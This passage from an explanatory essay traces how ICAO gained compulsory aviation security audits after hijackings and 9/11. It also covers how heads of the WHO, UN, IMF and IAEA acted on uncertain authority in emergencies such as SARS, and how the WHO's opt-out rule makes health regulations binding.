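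| Beijing Convention | Newer threats, such as using aircraft as weapons | September 2010 | July 2018 | Almost 8 years |

Governments ratified treaties faster during the wave of hijackings, although the comparison isn't exact, because the Montreal Convention needed ten ratifications to take effect, while the Beijing Convention needed 22. But these treaties did little to expand ICAO's powers. They put duties on the states that joined and left enforcement to national police and courts.

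ICAO credits its own and its members' actions with a considerable drop in hijackings in 1971. The Hague Convention can explain little of that drop, since it was in force for only the last eleven weeks of the year.

### Security standards for every member

The June 1970 Assembly also called for practical measures to protect airports and aircraft. ICAO published a security manual in November 1971 and sent draft standards to governments in December 1972. The Council adopted them on 22 March 1974 as Annex 17, according to ICAO's *Annex 17- Security*. The annex now covers subjects such as passenger screening, baggage, cargo and access to restricted airport areas.

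ICAO did not need to amend the Chicago Convention to set security standards in Annex 17, because the Convention allows standards on the subjects it lists and on any other matter concerning the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation that may seem appropriate. Annex 17 took longer to produce than either of the treaties of 1970 and 1971, but it covered every ICAO member, because a state had to give notice if it did not comply. It enlarged ICAO's mandate by adding a subject and by putting new duties on states.

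Governments have to turn these duties into national rules for airports and airlines, as Lefoyer (2025) explains in *ICAO’s evolving framework on aviation security*. As with the safety standards, ICAO had no regular way to check whether a government had done so.

### Why members would not punish states that sheltered hijackers

The Hague Convention set no penalty for a government that neither prosecuted nor extradited a hijacker. An international pilots' federation called a worldwide 24-hour stoppage for 19 June 1972 to protest governments' inaction. On the same day, after pressure from the United States, ICAO's Council ordered work on a treaty that would allow sanctions against such governments.

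A legal subcommittee met 21 times in Washington that September without reaching agreement. In January 1973, ICAO's Legal Committee failed to adopt an American proposal for joint boycotts of countries that harboured hijackers, and sent four other proposals to a diplomatic conference. An American spokesman was "modestly but only modestly satisfied", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *ICAO Fails to Adopt Measure Against International Skyjacking*.

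The conference met in Rome from 28 August to 21 September 1973, alongside another extraordinary Assembly. Delegates could not agree to amend the Chicago Convention or to add to the Hague and Montreal treaties, but they did adopt, by an overwhelming majority, ICAO's *Resolution Concerning Unlawful Interference With Civil Aviation* (1973).

A dispute over Israel made it harder for governments to agree on how to punish offenders, because they could not agree on who the offenders were. On 10 August, Israel had intercepted a Lebanese airliner that it believed was carrying terrorist leaders. It expected Lebanon and other Arab states to ask ICAO for sanctions against it, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Moves to Block Sanction Efforts by Arabs at ICAO Parley*. Israel responded with a list of 11 earlier attacks on aviation and said ICAO had done nothing to the offenders.

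This dispute can't be the whole explanation, though, because the talks had already failed twice before the interception. Many governments were willing to act against individual hijackers, but the bigger obstacle was probably that a sanctions treaty might have exposed them to a boycott or obliged them to boycott a friend. The episode also counts against a simple version of the great-power explanation, since the United States badly wanted the new powers and could not get them, even with the strong argument that hijackings gave it.

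Governments then tightened airport security themselves and negotiated bilaterally, and ICAO says these steps reduced hijackings. ICAO also claims in its history that the hijackings quickly ended some "endless political debates" in the organization, though the Rome conference suggests otherwise.

### What changed after Lockerbie

On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The bombers had used plastic explosive, which was hard to detect. Within six weeks, ICAO's Council had set up a group of experts on detection, and in March 1991 states adopted a convention requiring manufacturers to add a detectable chemical marker to plastic explosives.

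In the years before 2001, ICAO also sent experts to evaluate how well some countries applied Annex 17, but only where the government had volunteered. According to ICAO, these evaluations found "a significant shortfall in compliance worldwide". Even so, when members made safety audits compulsory in 1998, they did not include security.

The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 was a very visible failure of airport security, but it did not lead to compulsory security audits. One likely reason is that ICAO had never audited all its members on anything at that point, and governments had no tested scheme to adopt. They had one by September 2001, when ICAO's compulsory safety audits had been running for almost three years.

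### Fourteen months from the attacks to the first audit

ICAO's Assembly met a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Its Resolution A33-1, adopted in October 2001, was fairly cautious about audits. According to ICAO, it directed the Council and the Secretary General only to consider an audit programme covering airport security arrangements and national security programmes, and it told the Council to convene a conference of ministers.

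The ministers met in Montreal on 19 and 20 February 2002 and endorsed compulsory security audits of every member, in the same terms the Assembly had used for safety audits in 1998. In June, the Council adopted an Aviation Security Plan of Action, which created the Universal Security Audit Programme. Auditors began their first audit in November.

The Council also quickly approved changes to Annex 17 that extended some of its provisions to domestic flights, although ICAO had been set up to deal with international aviation. ICAO says this made Annex 17 unique among the annexes. All four aircraft hijacked on 11 September had been on domestic flights, so rules limited to international flights would not have covered them.

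The 9/11 attacks did more than speed up a reform already under way. Before the attacks, ICAO had the audit method and knew about the poor compliance, but its members had not moved to make security audits compulsory. They might have done so eventually, since they kept adding subjects to the safety audits. But without the attacks, they were very unlikely to go from a request to consider the idea to a working programme in just over a year.

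Members were less generous with money. Monica Dobie reported in the security trade press that the audits would cost at least $17.1 million and that ICAO planned to raise about $15.7 million (92 percent) through voluntary pledges. The United States had set aside $1.5 million for the first year. Dobie also wrote that ICAO's experts would need each government's permission before an audit, so the programme depended on states' cooperation, as the safety audits did. Each state also signs a memorandum of understanding with ICAO about the audits, and ICAO says 179 had signed the current version by the end of 2020.

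Between 2002 and 2007, auditors visited 181 ICAO member states. ICAO said the other nine were too dangerous to visit under UN security rules. Staff then made 172 follow-up visits and found "significant improvement", although much work remained before states would fully comply with Annex 17. ICAO did not revisit some states because they had no plan for correcting their faults or had made too little progress on one, so the results probably overstate the programme's success.

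### Who sees the results

Only the audited state and ICAO staff who need a security audit report may read it. ICAO restricts access because of "the special sensitivity of aviation security-related information" (*Confidentiality*). A report that describes how an airport fails to search bags could help someone plan an attack.

This was awkward for governments, because their citizens fly home from airports that other governments protect. In 2007 the Assembly asked for limited disclosure. All members can now see two charts for each audited state on a secure website, according to ICAO's *Limited Transparency*. One shows how fully the state has built its system for supervising security, and the other how far it complies with Annex 17.

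In February 2010 the Council added a quicker warning for the most serious cases. A "significant security concern" arises when a state lets flights continue without effectively applying minimum requirements for a critical control, such as passenger screening, and this creates an immediate risk. If an ICAO committee confirms the auditors' finding, ICAO notifies the state in writing within 15 days of the post-audit debriefing. The state then has at most 15 days to fix or reduce the problem. If it fails, ICAO tells all members that the state has an unresolved concern, but not what the concern is.

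### How the audits work now

From 2008 to 2013 ICAO carried out a second round of 177 audits, which looked more closely at whether each government could supervise security itself. Since January 2015 it has used continuous monitoring instead of giving every country the same kind of audit. There are three main types, according to ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activities*:

- Countries with the most developed systems mostly have their documents checked, with occasional visits.
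- Where a government already inspects its own airports but not well enough, auditors visit and concentrate on how it does so.
- Where a government does little or no checking, auditors spend more time watching security measures in operation.

ICAO may also postpone auditing a state that would gain little from an audit and refer the state to an assistance programme first. This is sensible if the faults are already obvious, but it delays a new measurement of some of the weakest systems.

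By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 188 of its 193 members. According to ICAO (2025), states had on average put in place 72.01 percent of what they need to supervise aviation security, and their average compliance with Annex 17 was 70.65 percent. Quality control, the government's own checks on whether security measures work, had the lowest average score, at 55.6 percent. In 39 percent of audited states, a lack of qualified inspectors with enough legal authority was a significant obstacle.

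Only 45 percent of members scored above 75 percent on supervision. ICAO aims for 65 percent to reach that level by 2027 and 80 percent by 2030. Meeting the first target would require very rapid improvement. Outsiders can't tell whether compliance with Annex 17 has improved, because ICAO changed its calculation method between 2022 and 2024 and does not compare the new figures with older ones.

The number of unresolved significant security concerns rose from 19 in eight states at the end of 2020 to 24 in 11 states at the end of 2024. Auditors identified eight more in 2025, and states resolved three, according to ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. The increase does not necessarily mean that airports have become less secure, since ICAO did few on-site audits during the pandemic and finds concerns only in the places it audits. It completed 28 security audits in 2025.

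Members gave ICAO a lasting right to information after 9/11 without matching resources, and funding is still a weak point. ICAO acknowledges that both of its audit programmes have come to depend more on voluntary money and staff on loan from governments. In 2025 its voluntary fund for aviation security received C$716,000 in contributions and spent about C$2.5 million.

### What secrecy buys and costs

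The best argument for keeping security audits confidential is that publishing a specific weakness before the government has fixed it would endanger passengers. Governments may also be more open with auditors if they know the findings will stay private. Secrecy may have helped win acceptance at the start, but it does not seem necessary to keep members in the programme, because ICAO has audited almost as many members for safety as for security, even though it makes the safety scores public.

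States had 34 security activities postponed between 2022 and 2024, more than three times as many as safety activities, and asked to postpone about 30 percent of security audits. ICAO publishes a bulletin twice a year naming the states that put off safety audits, which may partly explain the difference.

Even limited disclosure seems to have some effect. From 2022 to 2024, states dealt with 17 provisional security concerns before ICAO posted them on the secure website. Some would surely have acted anyway once told of an immediate risk, but the deadline gave them another reason to hurry.

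The public sees mostly good audit results because governments with poor ones have no reason to announce them. The Omani CAA's *Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance* (2025) advertised a good audit, and The Nation (Thailand)'s *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand's aviation security standards* (2025) reported another. In the same 2025 paper, ICAO named the six states with unresolved safety concerns, including Russia and Ecuador, but did not name the 11 with security concerns. Passengers therefore can't avoid those 11 countries' airports or press their governments to improve, and independent researchers can't test whether audits reduce attacks.

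ICAO could probably publish more without helping attackers. A country's overall score for its laws, staffing and inspections reveals much less than a description of a broken screening procedure. ICAO could also publish security concerns some time after the state has resolved them. So far, members have not made even the two summary charts public.

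## When agency heads act without clear authority

ICAO's members voted for both of its audit programmes before any compulsory audit took place. But in some emergencies, the head of an organization acted first, without clear authority, and member states complied, stayed silent or protested too weakly to stop the action. Afterwards, they wrote the practice into law, left it informal or cut it back.

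| Official | Action | Weak point in the authority | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dag Hammarskjöld, UN, 1956 | Organized a military force for Egypt | The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping | It became normal practice without a Charter amendment |
| Jacques de Larosière, IMF, 1982 | Made a loan to Mexico depend on new lending by private banks | The IMF has no power over banks | He repeated it for other debtors, and it later faded |
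| Gro Harlem Brundtland, WHO, 2003 | Warned travellers away from places with SARS | No rule gave the WHO this power | States wrote it into new regulations in 2005 |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA, from 2022 | Stationed experts at nuclear plants in a war zone | The IAEA Statute does not cover protecting plants in wartime | It continued by consent, without a new treaty |

Brundtland went furthest beyond her settled powers, and her case also has the clearest legal result.

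### What the WHO could do before SARS

In early 2003, the International Health Regulations, renamed and reissued in 1969, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments therefore had no duty to report severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia. Fidler (2003), in *SARS and International Law*, concluded that China's reluctance to share information broke no international obligation. Kreuder-Sonnen adds that the World Health Organization's secretariat could publish information about an outbreak only with the affected state's approval.

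The WHO had already loosened one of these limits in 1998, when its outbreak network began collecting reports from unofficial sources as well as governments. The World Health Assembly, where all members vote, endorsed this in 2001. But according to Fidler's *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control* (2003), neither the regulations nor the WHO's constitution expressly let it issue global alerts. Brundtland therefore had no clear authority to warn the world about what she learned from unofficial reports.

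### The alerts of March 2003

China's health ministry told the WHO on 11 February 2003 that an acute respiratory illness had affected 305 people in Guangdong province and killed five. Three days later it said the outbreak was coming under control. On 21 February a doctor from Guangdong spent a night in a Hong Kong hotel, where he apparently infected at least 16 other guests, according to Fleck's *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*. Those guests carried the disease to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

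*Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), a WHO report on SARS for that year's Assembly, gives the secretariat's account of its response. On 12 March, with dozens of hospital staff ill in Hanoi and Hong Kong, the secretariat issued a global alert and advised hospitals to isolate patients with similar illnesses. By 15 March it knew of more than 150 cases, which were spreading along air routes. It named the disease and issued emergency travel recommendations to health authorities, doctors and the public.

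David Heymann, who ran the WHO's work on communicable diseases, later said the organization had not managed to consult all its governments or its advisory bodies before the second alert. He had worried that other countries would not agree with it.

In its March alerts, the WHO told everyone to watch for the disease, without much harm to any single government. Brundtland took a more provocative step on 2 April, when the WHO advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, as UN News reported in *SARS spurs WHO advisory to avoid travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong* (2003). WHO officials said they had never before given such advice about specific areas with an outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *WHO warns against travel to China as world SARS cases top 2,200*.

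A WHO (2003) notice of 23 April added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto to the agency's SARS travel advice. The WHO added Taipei, Tianjin and Inner Mongolia on 8 May, according to VOA's *WHO Expands SARS Travel Warning* (2003), and extended the advice to all of Taiwan on 21 May. Kreuder-Sonnen counts ten areas covered by the advice. Although the advice was not binding, it could leave hotels empty.

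### China and Canada object

Brundtland also criticized China in public. WHO experts did not get into Guangdong until 3 April, and four days later she said their visit "should have happened earlier, in my opinion", as quoted in VOA's *China's Cooperation on SARS is Improving, Says WHO* (2003). China objected fiercely to the travel advice and at first held back information, which the old regulations allowed. On 18 April it ordered officials to stop concealing cases. Two days later it dismissed senior officials, then admitted to hundreds more cases in Beijing. Fleck describes mounting international pressure on China at the time, but the effect of the WHO's criticism is hard to separate from that of other governments and of the outbreak itself.

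Brundtland also sent experts to Taiwan, which is not a WHO member and which China claims as its territory. She recalled that she did this despite China's opposition, and said the WHO's constitution made her responsible for acting on behalf of global health (Shih, 2018, *Brundtland recalls WHO's defiance of China on Taiwan*).

Canada's protest was more successful. Ontario's public inquiry found that the Toronto warning took Canadian officials completely by surprise (SARS Commission, *WHO Travel Advisory*). A senior WHO official told the inquiry that an email giving notice had been lost or not read, but the inquiry could not confirm this. Health Canada (2003) sent a formal challenge, arguing that the decision relied on outdated data, and Canada's health minister telephoned Brundtland. Ontario's health minister then flew to Geneva with experts. On 29 April Brundtland announced that she was lifting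 the advice, saying that the outbreak had a "lower magnitude than seven days ago", according to PBS NewsHour's *SARS-Related Travel Advisory for Toronto Lifted* (2003).

Canadian critics had good arguments about the method. The WHO's criteria included at least 60 probable cases, community spread and exported cases. Nobody had shown that these were sound reasons to discourage travel, and a big city will reach 60 cases more easily than a small one. Of six people thought to have carried SARS out of Canada, only one was a visitor going home. On 23 April, Singapore had 189 probable cases to Toronto's 140 but received no warning.

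WHO officials replied that some Toronto cases had no known source and that infected people were still travelling. They were also working with incomplete data, partly because Ontario and the federal government shared information poorly. The WHO had better grounds for doubting that Toronto had controlled the disease than for the criteria it used. The disease was still spreading in a hospital when the warning ended, and a second wave began within a month.

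The inquiry reports that Toronto lost an estimated $950 million. The figure comes from a briefing on the economic impact of SARS as a whole, so it probably includes losses that the disease would have caused even without travel advice.

WHO officials told the inquiry that they had acted under the International Health Regulations, but this legal argument is weak because SARS was not on the regulations' list of diseases. Heymann more accurately called the response a "rollout" of how he hoped the regulations would work in future, which means that officials were applying rules the members had not yet adopted.

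### What members accepted

Brundtland asked the Assembly to approve these practices before the outbreak ended. Her draft of 16 May, in WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), would have let WHO issue global alerts after merely informing the government concerned. It used the same wording for sending WHO teams to investigate an outbreak, which suggested the teams might not need permission to enter.

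Governments accepted the alerts and rejected the suggestion about entry. The World Health Assembly's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), adopted on 28 May, lets the Director-General alert the world after informing the government, but under criteria "jointly developed with Member States". It requires the WHO to collaborate with national authorities on investigations and leaves out the phrase about informing them. In a second resolution, *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), the Assembly told the WHO to consult closely with affected states when it classified areas as having local transmission, and to limit the economic harm.

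Newspapers reported a large increase in the WHO's power. Fidler points out that Assembly resolutions do not bind states and that this one mostly confirmed existing practice. The exception, he says, was global alerts, which the WHO had issued without a clear basis and which now gained important political recognition. He considers Canada the only state that objected to the alerts, and notes that it disputed one warning, not the WHO's authority to issue warnings. His account understates China's resistance, though China did not stop the resolution.

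The secretariat seems to have planned this sequence. Heymann told the *Washington Post* that the resolution was meant to find out whether countries still accepted the WHO's use of unofficial information, so that "next time we can do what we're doing now". The newspaper also reported that the WHO had first wanted to put the new powers straight into the binding regulations but feared that members would reject them. Two years later, members included these powers in the 2005 regulations.

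It helped that the epidemic ended quickly. The WHO lifted its last travel warning, for Beijing, on 24 June 2003. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* gives a final count of 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. The secretariat credited its 15 March alert with much of the success, because the places that already had cases by then suffered the largest outbreaks, while almost every country that imported cases later kept them to a handful. The comparison is suggestive, but the countries that SARS reached later could also learn from the others' experience. It supports the alert much better than it supports the later advice against visiting particular cities.

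### Hammarskjöld and the Suez force

In the autumn of 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, which had nationalized the Suez Canal Company. The UN Charter makes the Security Council chiefly responsible for keeping the peace, but Britain and France used their vetoes to block it. The matter moved to the General Assembly, which can make recommendations but cannot order military action. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, proposed a UN force to supervise a ceasefire. On 4 November the Assembly gave Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, 48 hours to plan one.

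Hammarskjöld had a request from the member states, which Brundtland lacked in 2003. But no text defined such a force or set out how it should behave, so he largely invented the rules. The great powers would supply no troops. The soldiers would enter Egypt only with its consent and would not fight to impose a settlement. The Assembly approved his plan on 7 November, and the first troops landed about a week later.

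No state voted against the force. The Soviet Union and its allies abstained, and the United States supported it while pressing Britain and France to withdraw. Egypt let the troops in, but Israel refused to have them on its side of the line. The Soviet Union later refused to pay for the force, arguing that only the Security Council could create one. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the costs were proper UN expenses. Because the force depended on consent, the Court did not regard it as coercive action, which the Charter reserves to the Council.

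Peacekeeping has lasted, though the Charter still does not mention it. The Security Council, rather than the General Assembly, has set up nearly all later forces. Relying on the host country's consent also limited what the UN could do. In May 1967 Egypt told the UN to leave, Hammarskjöld's successor withdrew the troops, and war broke out within three weeks.

### De Larosière and Mexico's banks

Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt. It owed money to hundreds of commercial banks, and each bank would have liked to be repaid while the others lent more. If the IMF had simply lent to Mexico, much of the money could have gone straight to the banks.

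On 16 November Jacques de Larosière, the IMF's managing director, met leading bankers in New York. He told them he would not recommend that the IMF's Executive Board approve a loan of almost $4 billion until the banks promised $5 billion in new lending, and he gave them until mid-December to do so.

The IMF's founding treaty gave it no authority over private banks. It did require the Fund to protect its own money, and the managing director could decide when to put a loan before the Board. De Larosière used that ordinary power over timing as a threat when he asked the banks for something they could legally have refused.

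Most of the banks agreed to lend, because a Mexican default would have cost them more. Central banks, especially the US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker, also pressed reluctant lenders. By the time the IMF Board approved the Fund's own loan on 23 December 1982, the banks had pledged most of the money asked of them.

De Larosière used the same method, known as concerted lending, for Brazil and other debtors, though it was never written into the IMF's treaty as a power. By the late 1980s banks had built up reserves against losses and were less willing to lend again. Because the IMF waited for the banks to agree before it lent, they had leverage over its decisions. In 1989 the Board agreed that the IMF could sometimes lend before a country had settled with its banks.

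### Grossi at Ukraine's nuclear plants

Russian forces seized the Chernobyl site on the first day of their full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and a week later they seized Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear plant in Europe. The IAEA's Statute let it set safety standards and help states that asked, and its safeguards agreement with Ukraine let inspectors check nuclear material, but neither made the agency responsible for protecting reactors from war.

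Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, went to Ukraine within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion and proposed a mission to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Ukraine's state nuclear company objected in June because visiting an occupied plant might look like accepting Russian control. Grossi needed agreement from Ukraine, which lawfully owned the plant, and from Russia, whose army held it. He got both, crossed the front line on 1 September and left experts at the plant. By early 2023 the agency had people at all five of Ukraine's nuclear sites.

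The Board of Governors repeatedly passed resolutions criticizing Russia's actions and backing the agency's work. Russia voted against them but still let the experts in, perhaps because hosting them also allowed it to present itself as a responsible operator. The missions gave the outside world regular, independent reports on power cuts, shelling and cooling water at the plant.

Stationing experts at Zaporizhzhia was a lasting addition to the agency's work but hardly increased its power. Russia could keep the experts out of parts of the plant, and Grossi did not get the protection zone he had requested around it. If Russia or Ukraine had withdrawn its consent, the agency would have had no legal means of keeping them there.

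### H1N1 and mpox

The WHO's Director-General has had explicit power to declare an international health emergency since the 2005 regulations took effect. A committee of experts advises, but the Director-General decides. Two later disputes were therefore about whether the Director-General had judged well.

Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, made the first declaration of a public health emergency of international concern in April 2009, over a new strain of H1N1 influenza. In June she declared a pandemic, a decision that the WHO's influenza plan also left to her. Several governments had contracts that committed them to buying vaccine once a pandemic began. The illness turned out milder for most people than these governments had feared, and they were left with large stocks of unused vaccine.

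Critics in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly and the medical press accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat and suspected that drug companies had influenced it. The WHO had added to this suspicion by keeping the names of Chan's expert advisers secret until the pandemic was over. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of commercial influence, but it criticized the secrecy. E-International Relations reports that the backlash led to several restrictions on the WHO's authority. Researchers estimated only after this political damage that the virus had killed many times more people than the roughly 18,500 whose deaths laboratories had confirmed.

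Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, in July 2022. His committee had not reached a consensus, and he said nine members opposed a declaration and six favoured one. Opponents thought the disease was not severe enough, while supporters pointed to its rapid spread in countries where it had been rare. The regulations required him to consider the committee's advice along with other evidence, so he was entitled to disagree with the majority. He ended the emergency in May 2023, and the declaration did not provoke a backlash on the scale of 2009.

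Clear legal authority thus did not protect Chan, while Brundtland gained support with hardly any.

### Why some of these actions succeeded

All four officials in the table acted where the rules had a gap, and none defied an explicit ban. They also made only limited demands on states. Brundtland gave advice, de Larosière withheld a recommendation, and the other two sent people only where the host state let them in. If Brundtland had sent a team into Guangdong without permission, she would surely have failed. The Assembly's edits to her draft show how little support she would have had.

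Powerful states also gained from these actions, or at least lost little. American support was important in 1956 and 1982. During SARS, as Kreuder-Sonnen observes, other powerful states gained better protection while China and Canada were harmed. As a result, a government with a serious grievance found few allies.

Quick, visible results seem to have mattered even more after the event. Fighting stopped at Suez, Mexico did not default, and SARS disappeared within months, which helped revive the stalled talks on new health regulations. H1N1 turned out to be mild, which made the response look excessive. How a decision is judged is partly luck, since an official has to make it before anyone knows how bad the emergency will be.

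Famous successes can also make bold action look safer than it is. The Soviet Union turned against Hammarskjöld over the UN force he sent to the Congo in 1960 and demanded that three officials replace the single Secretary-General. Most governments defended the office, but the dispute over paying for the force brought the UN close to a financial breakdown.

### Who holds the official to account

Nobody elects the head of an international organization directly, and member states usually learn of an emergency decision too late to prevent it. E-International Relations objects on democratic grounds that officials who hold delegated powers are in effect granting themselves new ones. Emergency action also tends to be informal and secretive, and powerful states may use it for their own ends.

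Delay can also be harmful. The same essay suggests that the WHO's assertiveness over SARS saved lives, while its weaker response to Ebola in 2014 shows the danger of holding back. If the WHO had needed every government's approval first, China could have blocked it from acting in March 2003. But this argument justifies only the emergency measure. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that a permanent transfer of power also needs some form of democratic approval.

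By that standard, the SARS case does fairly well. The Assembly reviewed the alerts within about ten weeks and attached conditions, and governments negotiated the permanent rules over the next two years. De Larosière's demand received less scrutiny. He made it to bankers in private, and the Mexican public, who would have to repay the new loans, had no say.

Review by member states also does little to help a place harmed by a mistaken warning. Toronto had no right to appeal or to compensation. It got the warning lifted because Canada could send a minister and a team of experts to Geneva within days, which a poorer country might not have managed.

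## How health regulations bind states that do not object

In 2005 the WHO's members wrote much of what Brundtland had done during SARS into binding law. They needed no new treaty because the WHO's opt-out rule makes health regulations binding on every member that does not object. They used the rule again after COVID-19, and more of them objected than in 2005.

### Turning silence into consent

Article 21 of the constitution lists five subjects on which the Assembly may adopt regulations. The first covers "sanitary and quarantine requirements" and other procedures to stop disease spreading between countries. The others are more technical, such as the naming of diseases and the labelling of medicines. Under Article 22, regulations come into force for all members after due notice, except those that notify the Director-General of a rejection or reservation in time (English text reprinted in East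 Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974).

A state that rejects a regulation in time is not bound by any of it. A state can also make a reservation within the time limit, excluding or changing a particular part while accepting the rest. If at least a third of the other states object to the reservation and the state will not withdraw it, the Assembly can rule by majority vote that it is incompatible with the purpose of the regulations. The state must then withdraw the reservation or stay outside the regulations.

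Unlike regulations, treaties under Article 19 bind only the states that later ratify them. The Assembly must also approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, whereas regulations need only a simple majority. The South Centre (2025), a research organization of developing countries, draws this contrast between the WHO's recent amendments and its Pandemic Agreement. The difference matters most for governments that are busy or indifferent, because a country whose parliament never considers the subject is bound by a regulation but not by a treaty.

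### From three diseases to any emergency

In 1951 the Assembly used this power to merge the many quarantine treaties states had negotiated since the nineteenth century (Fidler 2004, *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*). The 1951 rules covered plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. The 1969 version dropped typhus and relapsing fever, and members removed smallpox in 1981, after its eradication (Phelan and Gostin 2025, *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*). The list shrank while new dangers such as Ebola and AIDS appeared.

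Under the old regulations, a country had to report outbreaks of the listed diseases, and in return other countries could take only limited measures against its travellers and goods. Fidler notes that governments often failed to report outbreaks, and that other governments imposed excessive restrictions on the countries affected.

| | 1969 regulations, as they stood in 2003 | 2005 regulations |
|---|---|---|
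| What states must report | Cholera, plague and yellow fever | Any event that may be an international emergency, whatever its cause |
| What information the WHO can use | Reports from governments | Also unofficial reports, after asking the government to verify them |
| Who declares an emergency | Nobody; no procedure existed | The Director-General, after hearing expert advice |
| Limits on travel and trade measures | A fixed maximum for each disease | Advice for each emergency, which states may exceed if they give reasons |
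| What states must be able to do at home | Maintain basic health controls at ports, airports and borders | Detect and respond to outbreaks throughout the country |

Members knew about these faults long before SARS. In 1995 the Assembly told the secretariat to start revising the regulations. The secretariat's draft of February 1998 would have required governments to report groups of symptoms, such as haemorrhagic fever, instead of named diseases. It won little support. The revision continued in the background for the next five years while governments argued about more pressing matters, including drug patents and access to AIDS medicines.

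After SARS, the same work took two years. In May 2003 the Assembly set a deadline of 2005, and in January 2004 the secretariat released a new draft. Members adopted the final text in May 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. No state rejected it, and only the United States and India made reservations.

SARS probably led governments to adopt stronger rules, and to adopt them sooner. In 1998 they could only imagine how the WHO might use unofficial reports and global alerts, but by 2004 they had seen it use both against a disease that no list could have included. The evidence isn't conclusive, because avian influenza was also alarming governments in early 2004.

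Member states rejected parts of the 2004 draft. It would have prohibited many travel and trade measures that went beyond the WHO's advice, and let the WHO request an end to excessive ones. The adopted text permits stricter measures if a state can justify them, and the WHO may only ask the state to reconsider. The draft would also have let the WHO's small Executive Board amend the technical annexes by consensus, but governments kept that power for the full Assembly.

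### One imagined outbreak

Suppose a severe pneumonia kills nine people, two of them nurses, in a border town in country A. The local clinic reports the deaths, and the health ministry has 48 hours to assess them. Officials use a flow chart in the regulations called the decision instrument. A few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require a report. For anything else, officials answer four questions:

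- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough to require notification. Here the deaths are serious and their cause is unknown, so the ministry must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, even if nobody has carried the disease abroad. It must then keep sending details such as laboratory results and case numbers. But the ministry answers the four questions itself, and it faces no penalty if it wrongly answers no.

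Suppose the government of A fears for its tourist season and says nothing about the outbreak. A local newspaper runs the story, and WHO staff see it. Before acting on the report, they must ask A to verify it. A has 24 hours to reply and to pass on whatever public health information it has. Meanwhile, country B finds two sick travellers from A and should tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. The WHO offers to help A investigate. If A refuses and the risk is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments. A has trouble keeping the outbreak secret, but it can still keep WHO experts out, because the regulations give them no right of entry.

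The Director-General next consults A about whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", the WHO's formal name for its alert. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General refers the question to an emergency committee of outside experts. A can state its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting. The committee gives its opinion, and the Director-General then makes the final decision, which A cannot veto. Denying states a veto was the largest single gain in the WHO's power to act without consent.

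Once the emergency is official, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations. These might be for A to screen passengers leaving its airports and for other countries to keep their borders open. The regulations define them as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. If Country C ignores them and bans everyone arriving from A, it must explain its reasons within 48 hours, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider. If C still refuses, A can negotiate or propose arbitration, but C can decline arbitration.

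The lack of penalties does the most harm at this last step. A government that honestly reports an outbreak may lose tourists and exports within days, while a government that overreacts to the report loses almost nothing. This gives other officials a reason not to report the next outbreak they find.

The duty to build the laboratories, surveillance and emergency staff that the system needs also went unenforced. States had five years to meet it, with extensions available, but in 2014 only about a third said they had.

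### Ebola and the limits of legal power

Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014. The disease crossed into Liberia and Sierra Leone, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said it was out of control. Chan, who was still Director-General, did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died. More than 11,000 had died by the end of the epidemic in 2016.

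Chan had the power to call the committee and make the declaration months earlier, so the regulations were not to blame for the delay. The criticism she had received over H1N1 may have made officials more cautious, though this is hard to prove. Nearly a quarter of the WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that it had not recommended.

An earlier declaration would have had a limited effect because the WHO had few people to send. It had cut its spending on emergencies after the 2008 financial crisis, and its budget for outbreaks and crises fell from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15. Although governments had given the WHO the legal lead in epidemics, in September 2014 the UN created a separate mission, its first for a health emergency, to coordinate the response to the largest Ebola epidemic in history. An independent panel concluded in 2015 that the WHO lacked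 the capacity and culture to run a full emergency response.

Members responded by changing the WHO and left the regulations unchanged. In 2016 they approved a Health Emergencies Programme that put emergency staff at headquarters and in the regional offices under a single chain of command, with $494 million for 2016–17. In 2015 they had created a contingency fund so that the WHO could pay for the first weeks of a response without waiting for donors. Its target was $100 million, but a year later donors had given or promised less than a third of that. The panel had also proposed raising members' compulsory dues by 5 percent, but members did not agree to any increase until 2017, and then only to 3 percent.

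The third reform was a system of voluntary evaluations, which began in 2016. A government invites foreign experts, who work with its own officials to score the country from 1 to 5 in areas such as laboratories, vaccination and emergency planning. More than 100 countries went through an evaluation before COVID-19. The evaluations resembled ICAO's safety assessments, which were voluntary until 1999, but the WHO's members never made theirs compulsory.

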